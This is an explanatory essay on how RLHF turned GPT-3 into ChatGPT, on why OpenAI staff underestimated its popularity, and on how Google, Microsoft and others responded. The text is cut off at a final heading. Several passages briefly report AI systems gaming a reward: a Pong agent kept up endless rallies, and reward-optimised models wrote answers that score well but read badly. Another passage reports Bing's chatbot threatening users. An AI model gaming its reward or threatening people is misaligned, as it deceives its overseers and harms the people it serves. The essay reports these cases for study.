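# Why OpenAI did not foresee the scale of ChatGPT's success, and what that shows about judging dual-use risk in advance

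## What was ChatGPT, and what did alignment research contribute to it?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that uses a language model to reply to a person's messages in an ongoing conversation. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released it on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and its staff expected a modest following. Within months it was one of the most popular internet applications ever. OpenAI had tuned it with methods that came largely from alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend. Many alignment researchers entered the field because they worry about what much more powerful AI systems could do, so the launch left them with the awkward question of whether research meant to make AI safer had also brought powerful AI closer. The answer depends first on what the tuning did and which models it was applied to.

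### What a base model does

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. To write, it picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model on a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting it to improve its predictions. A model with only this training is called a *base model*. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a base model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

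This training does not teach a model to treat a request as something to carry out. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the post of 27 January 2022 that announced InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, gives an example. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", GPT-3 produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on some random web page. The prediction was quite reasonable, because on a web page a line like that may well belong to a list of exercises, and then the most likely next line is another exercise.

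Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, ran GPT-3 on standard language tests and found that its share of usable answers fell steeply on most of them when they deleted the word "Answer" from the end of the prompt. When they instead put three worked examples into the prompt, GPT-3 could handle tests on which it had otherwise produced nothing usable. The model already had much of the ability, but a user had to know how to write a prompt whose most likely continuation was the answer.

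### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that get high scores from a second model, which researchers have trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers.

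The work began with *supervised fine-tuning*. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on the results. Some of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, a paid interface that lets developers use a model in their own software. At first the contractors had to write the prompts too, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions (presumably they had learnt that it did not follow them). During fine-tuning the model still learns to predict the next word, but in texts where a helpful answer follows a request. People can often tell which of two answers is better when they could not easily write a better one themselves, and training on demonstrations makes no use of that skill.

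Comparisons do. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors saw between four and nine answers from the model and ranked them. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. On these pairs OpenAI trained a *reward model*, a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Each pair carries a loss:

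$$\text{loss for one pair} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^{+}) - r_\theta(x,y^{-})\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y^{+}$ the answer the contractor preferred, $y^{-}$ the answer that lost, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ the score that the reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to any answer $y$. Training minimises this loss, averaged first over the pairs in each ranking and then over all the rankings. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and applying it to the gap between two scores gives an estimated probability that a person prefers the first answer. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other, and large when it scores much lower. If the winner scores 2 points above the loser, the estimate is 0.88 and the pair contributes about 0.13; if the winner scores 2 points below, the estimate is 0.12 and the pair contributes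 about 2.13. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar formula and compares it to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. The reward model therefore learns something like the average taste of a small hired group following OpenAI's instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues were careful not to call it "human values".

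Then comes the reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. The fine-tuned model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model, and an algorithm by the name of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No person has to read these answers, so the process can run through far more of them than contractors could ever rank. The danger is that the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a model that pushes hard enough for a high score will find answers that score well and read badly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and trained for a high value of

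$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the supervised model gives it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times likelier than it was at the start costs about $2.3\beta$.

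Christiano and colleagues had already seen a faulty reward model mislead a program playing the video game Pong. When they fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the beginning of training, the program sometimes learnt to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up endless rallies.

RLHF also made GPT-3 worse at some standard academic tests, an effect that researchers call the *alignment tax*. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on into the reinforcement learning. The procedure took little computing. The largest model needed 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at a million billion operations a second), against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. OpenAI suggested that so little training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

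### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Several models lie between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and their names are a nuisance, because "InstructGPT" covers models with different tuning.

| Model | Date | Starting point | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 2020 | – | None; a base model |
| InstructGPT, research version | January 2022 | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF |
| InstructGPT on the API (text-davinci-001) | January 2022 | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only |
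| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | GPT-3.5 base model | Supervised fine-tuning only |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 series | RLHF |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 series | Supervised fine-tuning on conversations, then RLHF |

The entries for the three text-davinci models come from an index that OpenAI published for researchers and has since removed. Ye and colleagues reported its contents, and an appendix to *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces two of the entries in the same terms.

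OpenAI's customers were probably not using a model trained with RLHF when the company announced InstructGPT in January 2022, though anyone who read about it then would have supposed they were. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI said that the versions on the API used "a similar but slightly different training method". According to the index, that method was supervised fine-tuning on answers that people had written and on model answers that contractors had rated seven out of seven. Human judgement still helped determine which answers the model learned to imitate, but there was no reward model to train against. On this account, text-davinci-003, which appeared only two days before ChatGPT, was the first in the text-davinci line to be trained with full RLHF. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quoted the data-labelling company Scale, which described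 text-davinci-003 as a "true" RLHF model, in contrast to text-davinci-002.

The base model had also changed. Ye and colleagues trace the GPT-3.5 series to code-davinci-002, which was trained on ordinary text and billions of lines of computer code. *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023) dates that model's release on OpenAI's API to 15 March 2022. So a comparison between ChatGPT and the GPT-3 of 2020 mixes the effect of the tuning with the effect of a newer base model.

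OpenAI (2022) reported that it trained ChatGPT with the InstructGPT procedure but used different data. Trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue. Trainers also talked with the chatbot and ranked alternative versions of its messages. OpenAI trained reward models on the rankings, fine-tuned the chatbot with PPO, and repeated the process several times. It started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. AIwire (2022) identified this model as text-davinci-003, but OpenAI named only the series in its post.

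In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user asks about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he had been very excited to be there, whereas ChatGPT first noted that he had died in 1506 and then answered hypothetically. Some of ChatGPT's habits came directly from people's rankings of its replies. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Leike says that nobody explicitly put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI"; the people who ranked replies happened to favour it.

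By 2026 this recipe was only part of how developers tuned an assistant. They also ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and used other models to grade much of the output. OpenAI has offered customers a version of this, described in its *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*.

### Why RLHF counts as alignment research

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and at the London laboratory DeepMind, developed RLHF for reasons that had little to do with chatbots. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. A programmer who tries to specify a reward for cleaning a table may end up with a robot that maximises the formula and leaves the table dirty. Christiano and colleagues connected this difficulty to the broader worry that AI systems might pursue objectives at odds with human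 values, and proposed that people judge a system's behaviour instead of specifying a reward for it. In one demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learnt to do backflips from 900 comparisons of short video clips, which took a person less than an hour to make.

OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used it to steer the style of a text and to write summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gave "longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems" as part of the team's motive. The researchers meant this work as a first step. People cannot reliably judge the work of a system much more capable than they are, so the researchers hoped to build from direct human judgement towards having AI systems help people judge. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues still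 described RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems.

Not all of ChatGPT's tuning came from alignment research. Other groups were fine-tuning language models on instructions at about the same time, using collections of academic language tasks, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that companies commonly tune models on human data to suit their own products. The distinctive contribution of alignment research was the learned reward and the training against it. Many of the people also came from alignment research, since InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team. It was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product.

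### Dual use, direction and size

*Dual-use research* is research intended to do good that can also cause harm. In biology, for example, an experiment that helps doctors prepare for a dangerous virus may also help someone make one. In AI, the dual-use research at issue here is safety research that also speeds up AI development. RLHF could cause harm this way without anyone misusing it. If it makes language models more useful, companies earn more from them, investors and rivals put in more money, and powerful AI may arrive earlier, with less time to make it safe.

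Judging such research beforehand means estimating both its *direction*, which is whether a technique makes AI products more or less valuable, and its *size*, which is by how much. The two are easy to confuse. In January 2022 OpenAI could already report that its contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, which is evidence about direction. That result did not show whether a chatbot with similar tuning would draw a hundred thousand users or a hundred million. The distinction matters because a researcher who is sure of the direction might reasonably go ahead if the likely speed-up is a few days and hold back if it is a year. It also means that people at OpenAI could be astonished by the number of users without having had any good reason to doubt that a model that follows instructions would sell better than one that doesn't.

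## What did OpenAI's staff expect, and how far off were they?

OpenAI's staff disagreed about ChatGPT before they released it. Some doubted that people would know what to do with it, and some wanted to wait for a better model. Even those who pushed for the release seem to have hoped for little more than a respectable number of users and some useful feedback. Several employees guessed how many users it would get, and according to later accounts, only one came close.

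### How the launch came about

The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), based on interviews with four members of the team, traces the chatbot to WebGPT, a December 2021 project in which a model searched the internet and wrote answers. The team liked WebGPT's conversational interface and began building a similar one for GPT-3.5, called "Chat with GPT-3.5". Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023) gives the more technical motive that one team wanted to improve GPT-3 through reinforcement learning, and a chatbot would provide constant feedback from users. On this account, the chatbot began as a way to improve the model and only later became a public product.

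Greg Brockman, OpenAI's cofounder and president, told Kahn that the first testers did not like the chatbot as much as the company had hoped and weren't sure what to talk to it about. So OpenAI put it aside for a while and tried to build bots to help professionals in particular fields. That also went badly, partly because the company lacked the right data to train them. Brockman described the eventual release as almost a Hail Mary, a desperate last attempt.

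The Verge's interviewees remember a debate about whether to narrow the chatbot to help with meetings, writing or coding. John Schulman, another cofounder, argued for keeping it broad. This account is compatible with Brockman's, but it suggests that OpenAI chose a general chatbot because Schulman believed in it rather than, as Brockman tells it, because the specialist ones had failed.

The team gave a prototype to about 50 friends and family members. Nick Turley, who runs the product side of ChatGPT, emailed each of them daily to ask how it was going. Liam Fedus, a researcher on the team, told The Verge he could not recall exact figures but thought about 10 per cent used it daily. Two testers, both company founders, had it open from the start of the working day and talked to it for 12 to 16 hours.

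A tenth of the 50 testers is five people. Even if the testers had been a random sample, a count of five would fit a true rate anywhere between about 3 and 22 per cent. They were far from random, because they knew someone at OpenAI, and they also got a personal email every day. More importantly, a test of this kind can only measure how many people keep using a chatbot after someone gives it to them. The number of users after a public launch also depends on how many people hear about it, and the private test fixed that number at 50.

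The team later saw the daily users as a sign that the chatbot had staying power, but it is less clear what they made of them at the time. Schulman told Heaven in early 2023 that the beta testers' impressions had been positive, and Fedus said the private beta had given the team confidence that people might enjoy the product. This conflicts with what Brockman had said in January. They may have had different trials in mind, since Schulman spoke of several months of testing and Brockman of a trial that came before the specialist bots. Or they may have remembered the same lukewarm result and described it differently. If five people in fifty use a product every day, the other forty-five may still like it and use it only occasionally.

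OpenAI had decent reasons to wait. GPT-4 was already in development, and building the chatbot on the better model would have made sense. Fedus and Christina Kim, another researcher, recall colleagues who wanted to launch something more polished, especially after other companies' bots had failed in public. Facebook had just taken its Galactica bot offline because it generated false research. OpenAI had shown a chatbot earlier in 2022 at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, and almost nobody noticed. The team considered chatbots a backwater of machine learning with no successful precedents.

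Schulman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to release it anyway. Both thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Fedus and Kim say that Schulman had the deciding vote.

Competition probably mattered as well. The Verge cites reporting in The New York Times that some of the team feared rivals would release chatbots first. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had an unreleased chatbot. According to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, a digest of an article from the chatbot's third anniversary, Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market, while some employees worried that the company was rushing out an unfinished product.

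The accounts of the rivalry are weak evidence about how many users anyone expected, because none of them includes a number. The rivalry does fit a little awkwardly with a launch that nobody thought important, since people don't usually race to be first with something they expect to flop. But a company can want to be first even if it expects a small audience, for the feedback or for its standing in the field.

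Schulman made the final decision with two weeks left in November. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of those two weeks red teaming, or attacking its own system to find weaknesses. Kim says they had built most of the system by then but had not tested its security.

OpenAI judged ChatGPT safe enough to release partly because it expected a modest launch. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the team had not thought of the model as a completely new risk. GPT-3.5 was already available, and it wrote all the same unwanted things that ChatGPT did. Schulman worried mainly that the model made things up. The team ran what he called limited evaluations, found ChatGPT a bit more factual and safe than other models, and released it.

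That is a reasonable way to find out whether one answer from ChatGPT is more dangerous than one answer from GPT-3.5. But it doesn't account for the number of answers, or for what investors and competitors might do if a great many people used ChatGPT. Agarwal said that the risk "felt fine" for a research preview, which is what OpenAI's staff thought ChatGPT was at the time. Anyone who expected a hundred million users would have had to think about the risk quite differently.

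### What they guessed

Before the launch, OpenAI employees guessed in a poll on Slack, a workplace messaging service, how many users ChatGPT would get. Most guessed between 10,000 and 50,000, according to The Verge. When someone suggested a million, others said this was wildly optimistic.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel had told a similar story a year earlier in The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023). They reported that some of the employees who knew about the launch ran a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000 (quoted in Willison 2023). Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) adds that OpenAI provisioned its servers for 100,000 users.

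These accounts don't quite agree, because if somebody guessed a million, 100,000 was not the highest guess. There may have been two contests, or someone may have mentioned a million in conversation without placing a bet. Hao and Warzel heard about the betting pool from a single employee, who might easily have forgotten an outlier that everyone dismissed.

The two accounts also differ over what people were guessing, which matters more for working out how far off they were. The bets in The Atlantic were for the first week, but The Verge gives no period for the Slack poll. A guess of 50,000 users was bad for the first week and far worse as a forecast of how many users ChatGPT would ever have.

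The three accounts come from only two independent lines of reporting. One is Hao's research for her book, which Willison mentions also informed the article in The Atlantic, and the other is the interviews in The Verge. Both put the typical guess at 100,000 or lower. Neither includes the number of people who took part. Many employees could not have, because, according to Hao and Warzel, staff who weren't directly involved, including people who worked on safety, often didn't realise the launch had happened.

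The server capacity is the strongest evidence of what staff expected, because underestimating demand would mean turning users away, while a wrong guess in an office pool would matter little. Engineers normally allow for more traffic than they expect, which suggests that they expected fewer than 100,000 people. This evidence is not conclusive, because spare capacity for a language model is expensive. Altman said after the launch that each exchange cost OpenAI "single-digit cents" in computing, so the company may have accepted some risk of overload to save money.

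### What they remembered expecting

Several of the people involved have also described their expectations in interviews. Almost all of this evidence dates from after ChatGPT's release, some of it from two years later.

The earliest statement dates from 12 January 2023, when Altman said at an event for investors in San Francisco that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", including hype. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told Kahn that the response was "definitely surprising", and Brockman admitted he was among those who hadn't known whether ChatGPT would work. In March, Schulman told Heaven that he had expected ChatGPT to strike people as intuitive and to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public. Fedus said he knew the odds were against a general-purpose chatbot, given how many had come before.

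Schulman's expectation is the most informative of these, because it was right about the direction and wrong only about the size.

Altman probably just meant "a lot less" when he said he had expected an order of magnitude less of "everything". A tenth of the first week's million users would be 100,000, the same as the top bet in the pool. But Altman was speaking six weeks after the launch, when the total was in the millions by any count. If he meant a tenth of that total, he had expected far more than the 10,000 to 50,000 that most of his staff guessed.

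In November 2023, a year after the launch, he said that they did think it would be a hit. This may be consistent with what he had said in January, although the two remarks seem to conflict. A research preview that drew 100,000 people in a week would have been a hit by OpenAI's standards at the time, and someone could have expected that and still been wrong by a factor of ten. The later remark is also less reliable, because a chief executive whose product has been so successful has some reason to remember having predicted it.

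People who know how something turned out tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Most of OpenAI's staff instead remember not expecting ChatGPT to be so successful, which counts in favour of their testimony. But surprise makes a good story, and stories tend to get neater when people retell them for two years. Employees put the phrase "low-key research preview" on laptop stickers. According to Kahn, the company's critics thought the release itself dangerous, so surprise is also convenient for OpenAI.

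Kahn also notes that OpenAI was raising money when it released ChatGPT, and that a cynic might suppose it timed the launch to impress investors. The company says the timing was a coincidence. If the cynic were right, somebody at OpenAI must have expected the chatbot to attract attention, but they need not have expected a million users, since fewer could have impressed investors.

### What they did at the time

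Documents and decisions from November 2022 do not rely on people's memories, but there are few of them. In its launch post, quoted by The Verge (2023), OpenAI wrote that the purpose was to "get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". Altman announced the chatbot in a tweet and invited people to try talking to it.

OpenAI's modest tone about ChatGPT is only limited evidence that it had low expectations. Fedus told Heaven that the team had not wanted to oversell ChatGPT as a big fundamental advance, and according to Briefly, staff were told not to present it as a product launch. A company could give that instruction even if it privately expected a success.

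OpenAI's practical arrangements are better evidence of what its staff expected. Turley said he would certainly not have wanted to launch right before a winter holiday week if he had known ChatGPT would be a big deal. He planned to release it and look at the results after the break. Within hours of the launch, users in Japan had overwhelmed the servers. Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023) reported that OpenAI then moved some of the traffic to the supercomputer on which it trained its models, and that longer-term work on GPT-4 became a lower priority. OpenAI is unlikely to have planned to run a chatbot on the machine it needed for its next model. It also had no paid version of ChatGPT at launch, and introduced a $20-a-month subscription only in February 2023.

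A lawsuit by Elon Musk has since made many of OpenAI's internal papers public. Musk, who cofounded the company and later left, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in California in the spring of 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the exhibits released between 29 April and 1 May. They deal mainly with the issues in dispute, which were the company's founding, funding and control. The exhibits closest in date to ChatGPT's launch are from October 2022 and concern OpenAI's valuation.

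Helen Toner, who sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, testified that the board learnt of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Toner had seen screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) adds that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board hearing little about what the company was doing. If management also failed to tell the board about important things, its silence about ChatGPT doesn't show that Altman thought the launch was minor.

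The court papers also include partial depositions of Altman, Brockman, Murati and others, according to the newsletter Sources. The witnesses testified in 2025, so any testimony about the launch is also from memory, though under oath. The Slack poll would be better evidence than any of these recollections, if it still exists with its date and exact question.

### How large was the miss?

Forecasts of this kind are easiest to compare as ratios. Suppose one employee guessed 10,000 users and another 50,000, and a million came. Subtraction makes them look equally wrong, by 990,000 and 950,000, although the second guess was five times better. A logarithmic scale keeps the difference visible. It measures the miss in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten:

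$$\text{miss} = \log_{10}\frac{\text{outcome}}{\text{forecast}}$$

A correct forecast scores 0, a forecast ten times too low scores 1, and one a hundred times too low scores 2. Forecasts that are too high get negative scores.

ChatGPT reached about 1,000,000 users. The top of the common range in the Slack poll was 50,000, which was too low by a factor of 20, or about 1.3 orders of magnitude. A guess of 10,000 was too low by a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude. The highest bet in The Atlantic's account, 100,000, was too low by a factor of 10, or one order of magnitude.

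| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio | Miss in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the first five days | 10,000 to 50,000 | About 1 million | 20 to 100 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Users in the first five days | 100,000 (highest bet) | About 1 million | 10 | 1.0 |
| Users after two months, lower count | 10,000 to 50,000 | Over 30 million | 600 to 3,000 | 2.8 to 3.5 |
| Users after two months, higher count | 10,000 to 50,000 | About 100 million | 2,000 to 10,000 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
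| Revenue in 2023 | $200 million | Perhaps $0.5 to $1 billion | 2.5 to 5 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Revenue in 2024 | $1 billion | About $4 billion | 4 | 0.6 |

The figure of a million users in five days comes from OpenAI executives. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, traced it to a single tweet by Altman, while Hao and Warzel attribute the announcement to Brockman. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt the number but noted that it was imprecise and came from someone with an incentive to promote the product. Even if the true number had been half a million, every miss in the first two rows would shrink by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. The bets also covered a full week, while the count stopped after five days, so the real miss was if anything slightly larger.

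The two-month rows need more caution because nobody is known to have made a forecast for that date. They show how wrong the Slack guesses were only if people meant them as a total. If people meant the first week, only the first row is a fair comparison. It is unclear from the published accounts which they meant, and the size of the error differs by about 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude between the two readings.

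Estimates of how many users ChatGPT had after two months also differ widely. The best-known figure is 100 million, an estimate associated with the investment bank UBS, whose analysts wrote in February 2023 that they could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster. Business Insider credits the figure to Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. The Verge says more than 30 million. Forbes estimated 5 million or more in its February and March 2023 issue, though it presumably went to press some weeks before the two months were up.

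Traffic estimates may count the same person more than once, for example on a phone and a laptop, and not every website visitor is a registered user. That could account for much of the gap between 30 million and 100 million, which is about half an order of magnitude. The UBS estimate was 20 times Forbes's. Estimates of ChatGPT's users at the start of 2023 therefore differed by a factor as large as the error in the better Slack poll guesses about the first week.

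Korzekwa concluded that ChatGPT's growth was exceptional but probably not the fastest ever, and found that the mobile game Pokémon GO had grown faster. The forecasts were still far too low, since a guess of 50,000 was a hundred times too small even on the lowest of the three counts.

According to documents that Kahn saw, OpenAI expected revenue of just under $30 million in 2022. Counting on ChatGPT to attract customers, it forecast $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024. In December 2024, The Verge described ChatGPT as a "$4 billion revenue engine". By that rough figure, the 2024 forecast was too low by a factor of four, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. If the $4 billion excludes what developers paid for the API, the company's total revenue was higher and the forecast was further off.

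OpenAI's revenue for 2023 has to be inferred. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), an essay on the company's growth, puts OpenAI's annual recurring revenue in January 2024 at roughly $2 billion. That figure is one month's income multiplied by twelve, not what the company earned in 2023. Suppose revenue started 2023 at an annual rate of $30 million and ended it at $2 billion. If it rose in a straight line, the year's total was about $1 billion. If it grew by the same percentage every month, the total was nearer $470 million, because most of the money came in late. Either way, the forecast was too low, by a factor of between two and five.

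OpenAI's revenue forecasts were much more accurate than its staff's guesses about user numbers. The comparison is partly unfair, because the forecasters already knew that ChatGPT was very popular and were preparing figures for a business, while the staff were posting guesses in Slack. The forecasters expected revenue to grow about 33-fold between 2022 and 2024, and it grew about 130-fold. On a logarithmic scale, they foresaw 1.5 of the 2.1 orders of magnitude. At least for forecasting growth, a few weeks of watching real users seems to have been more useful than all the months of private testing.

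Revenue also tends to grow more slowly than use. Anyone could try ChatGPT for free within minutes of hearing about it, but a company has to decide to buy something. Even in early 2026, OpenAI had just over 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in 18. Forecasts of users and revenue can therefore miss by very different amounts, even when the same people make them on the same day.

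As ChatGPT approached a billion users, OpenAI overestimated how fast it would grow. The company announced on 31 July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users, and CTV News reported that it had expected to get there earlier in the year but had met stronger competition. It had been at 900 million in late February, so the error was small, less than 0.05 on the logarithmic scale. By 29 September 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 1,200 times the guess that people on Slack had called wildly optimistic. That figure comes from OpenAI and was reported by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

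Investors had been less surprised than the staff. In October 2022, a month before the launch, Musk complained to Altman about OpenAI's reported $20 billion valuation in a text message that became an exhibit at the trial. In January 2023, Kahn gave the reported valuation as $29 billion, 1.45 times as high. Over the same weeks, the number of users exceeded the typical guess by a factor of hundreds. A valuation covers everything a company may ever do, so one popular product should change it less than it changes that product's user count. Still, people with billions at stake had thought OpenAI's technology very valuable before the launch, and some of them had seen a good deal of it. Microsoft, for example, had been working with the company since 2016.

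## How did rivals respond, and did the launch speed up AI development?

Google had less excuse than anyone for being caught unprepared by a chatbot. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and almost every other large language model, and by 2021 they had built LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tried LaMDA at home with his son while it played the planet Pluto. In the interview *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (Newton and Roose, 2023), he recalled that Pluto became very lonely and that talking to it made him sad.

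Google let few outsiders try its language models. The novelist Robin Sloan tested a writing assistant built by Google researchers, and told Fortune (2023) that it raised his expectations and then disappointed him "in a thousand little ways". In May 2022 Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an app that gave selected users a restricted version of its language model LaMDA. The next month a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that LaMDA was sentient. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, now describes the LaMDA that Lemoine talked to as an early version of ChatGPT, according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*.

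### Google's scramble

The Peak reported that within weeks of ChatGPT's release, a Google employee asked Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. According to CNBC, Dean replied that wrong answers could damage Google's reputation far more than a start-up's, so Google had to move more cautiously.

Google did not stay cautious for long. Later that December, The New York Times reported that its management had declared a "code red". Pichai has always denied issuing one, though he told Newton and Roose that other people had probably sent emails using the phrase and that he was asking teams to move with urgency. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, said the order was to put generative AI into every major Google service with more than a billion users within months. Newton had heard that employees' promotions and bonuses now depended on AI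 goals. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had not run the company for years, came back to help.

Google gave Sissie Hsiao, the manager in charge of its voice assistant, 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT, according to a 2025 Wired history of the episode. She took about 100 people from other teams to build what became Bard.

Google also shortened its reviews. The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) described a fast-track process for getting AI projects out sooner. When asked whether safety checks still applied, Pichai said Google was only trying to remove the bottlenecks that a big company creates. He added that its work on privacy and safety was, if anything, more important than before, and that it could have released some products earlier. He gave no figures that would show whether Google had shortened its reviews without dropping any checks.

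Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day, more than three times what OpenAI was reportedly worth. Investors seem to have taken the mistake, and an unimpressive presentation on the same day, as signs that Google might lose its dominance in search.

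Bard opened to the public on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT, to lukewarm reviews. Pichai said that by choosing to run Bard on one of its smaller models, Google had put a "souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* that Bard's product lead was assuring employees that Bard was "not search".

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Pichai discussed the merger in Decoder's *Google’s Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft* (2023). Google had owned DeepMind since 2014 and until the merger had let the two laboratories run largely separate research programmes. The merger may have been Google's most important response in the long run, because the new laboratory built Gemini, the family of models that Google's chatbot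 now runs on.

### Microsoft, Meta, Baidu and Anthropic

Microsoft was already interested in OpenAI and afraid of Google before ChatGPT. In a 2019 internal email, made public through *United States v. Google*, the government's antitrust case over internet search, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned that Microsoft might need several years before it could even try to compete with Google's AI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year and announced a much larger investment, reportedly worth $10 billion, on 23 January 2023. Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* puts Microsoft's total investment at more than $13 billion.

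The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, that Microsoft and OpenAI were already in advanced talks about new funding. The launch can therefore at most have changed the terms of their January 2023 deal or sped up its signing.

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft released a version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on GPT-4. The chatbot soon became notorious for threatening users and telling Roose it loved him. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he wanted to make it dance. Pichai answered that Nadella had probably said this so that interviewers would ask Pichai about it.

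The other companies made their announcements within a few weeks of one another. Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers in late February and set up a group to build generative AI products. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, presented its Ernie Bot on 16 March with recorded demonstrations, and the company's shares fell during the event.

Anthropic had finished training a first version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022, but kept it private, partly because it did not want to start a race. So at least three companies had a working chatbot of this general kind when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Anthropic held Claude back for about nine months in total, and released it on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch and on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

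### Did Google misjudge the demand, or hold back on purpose?

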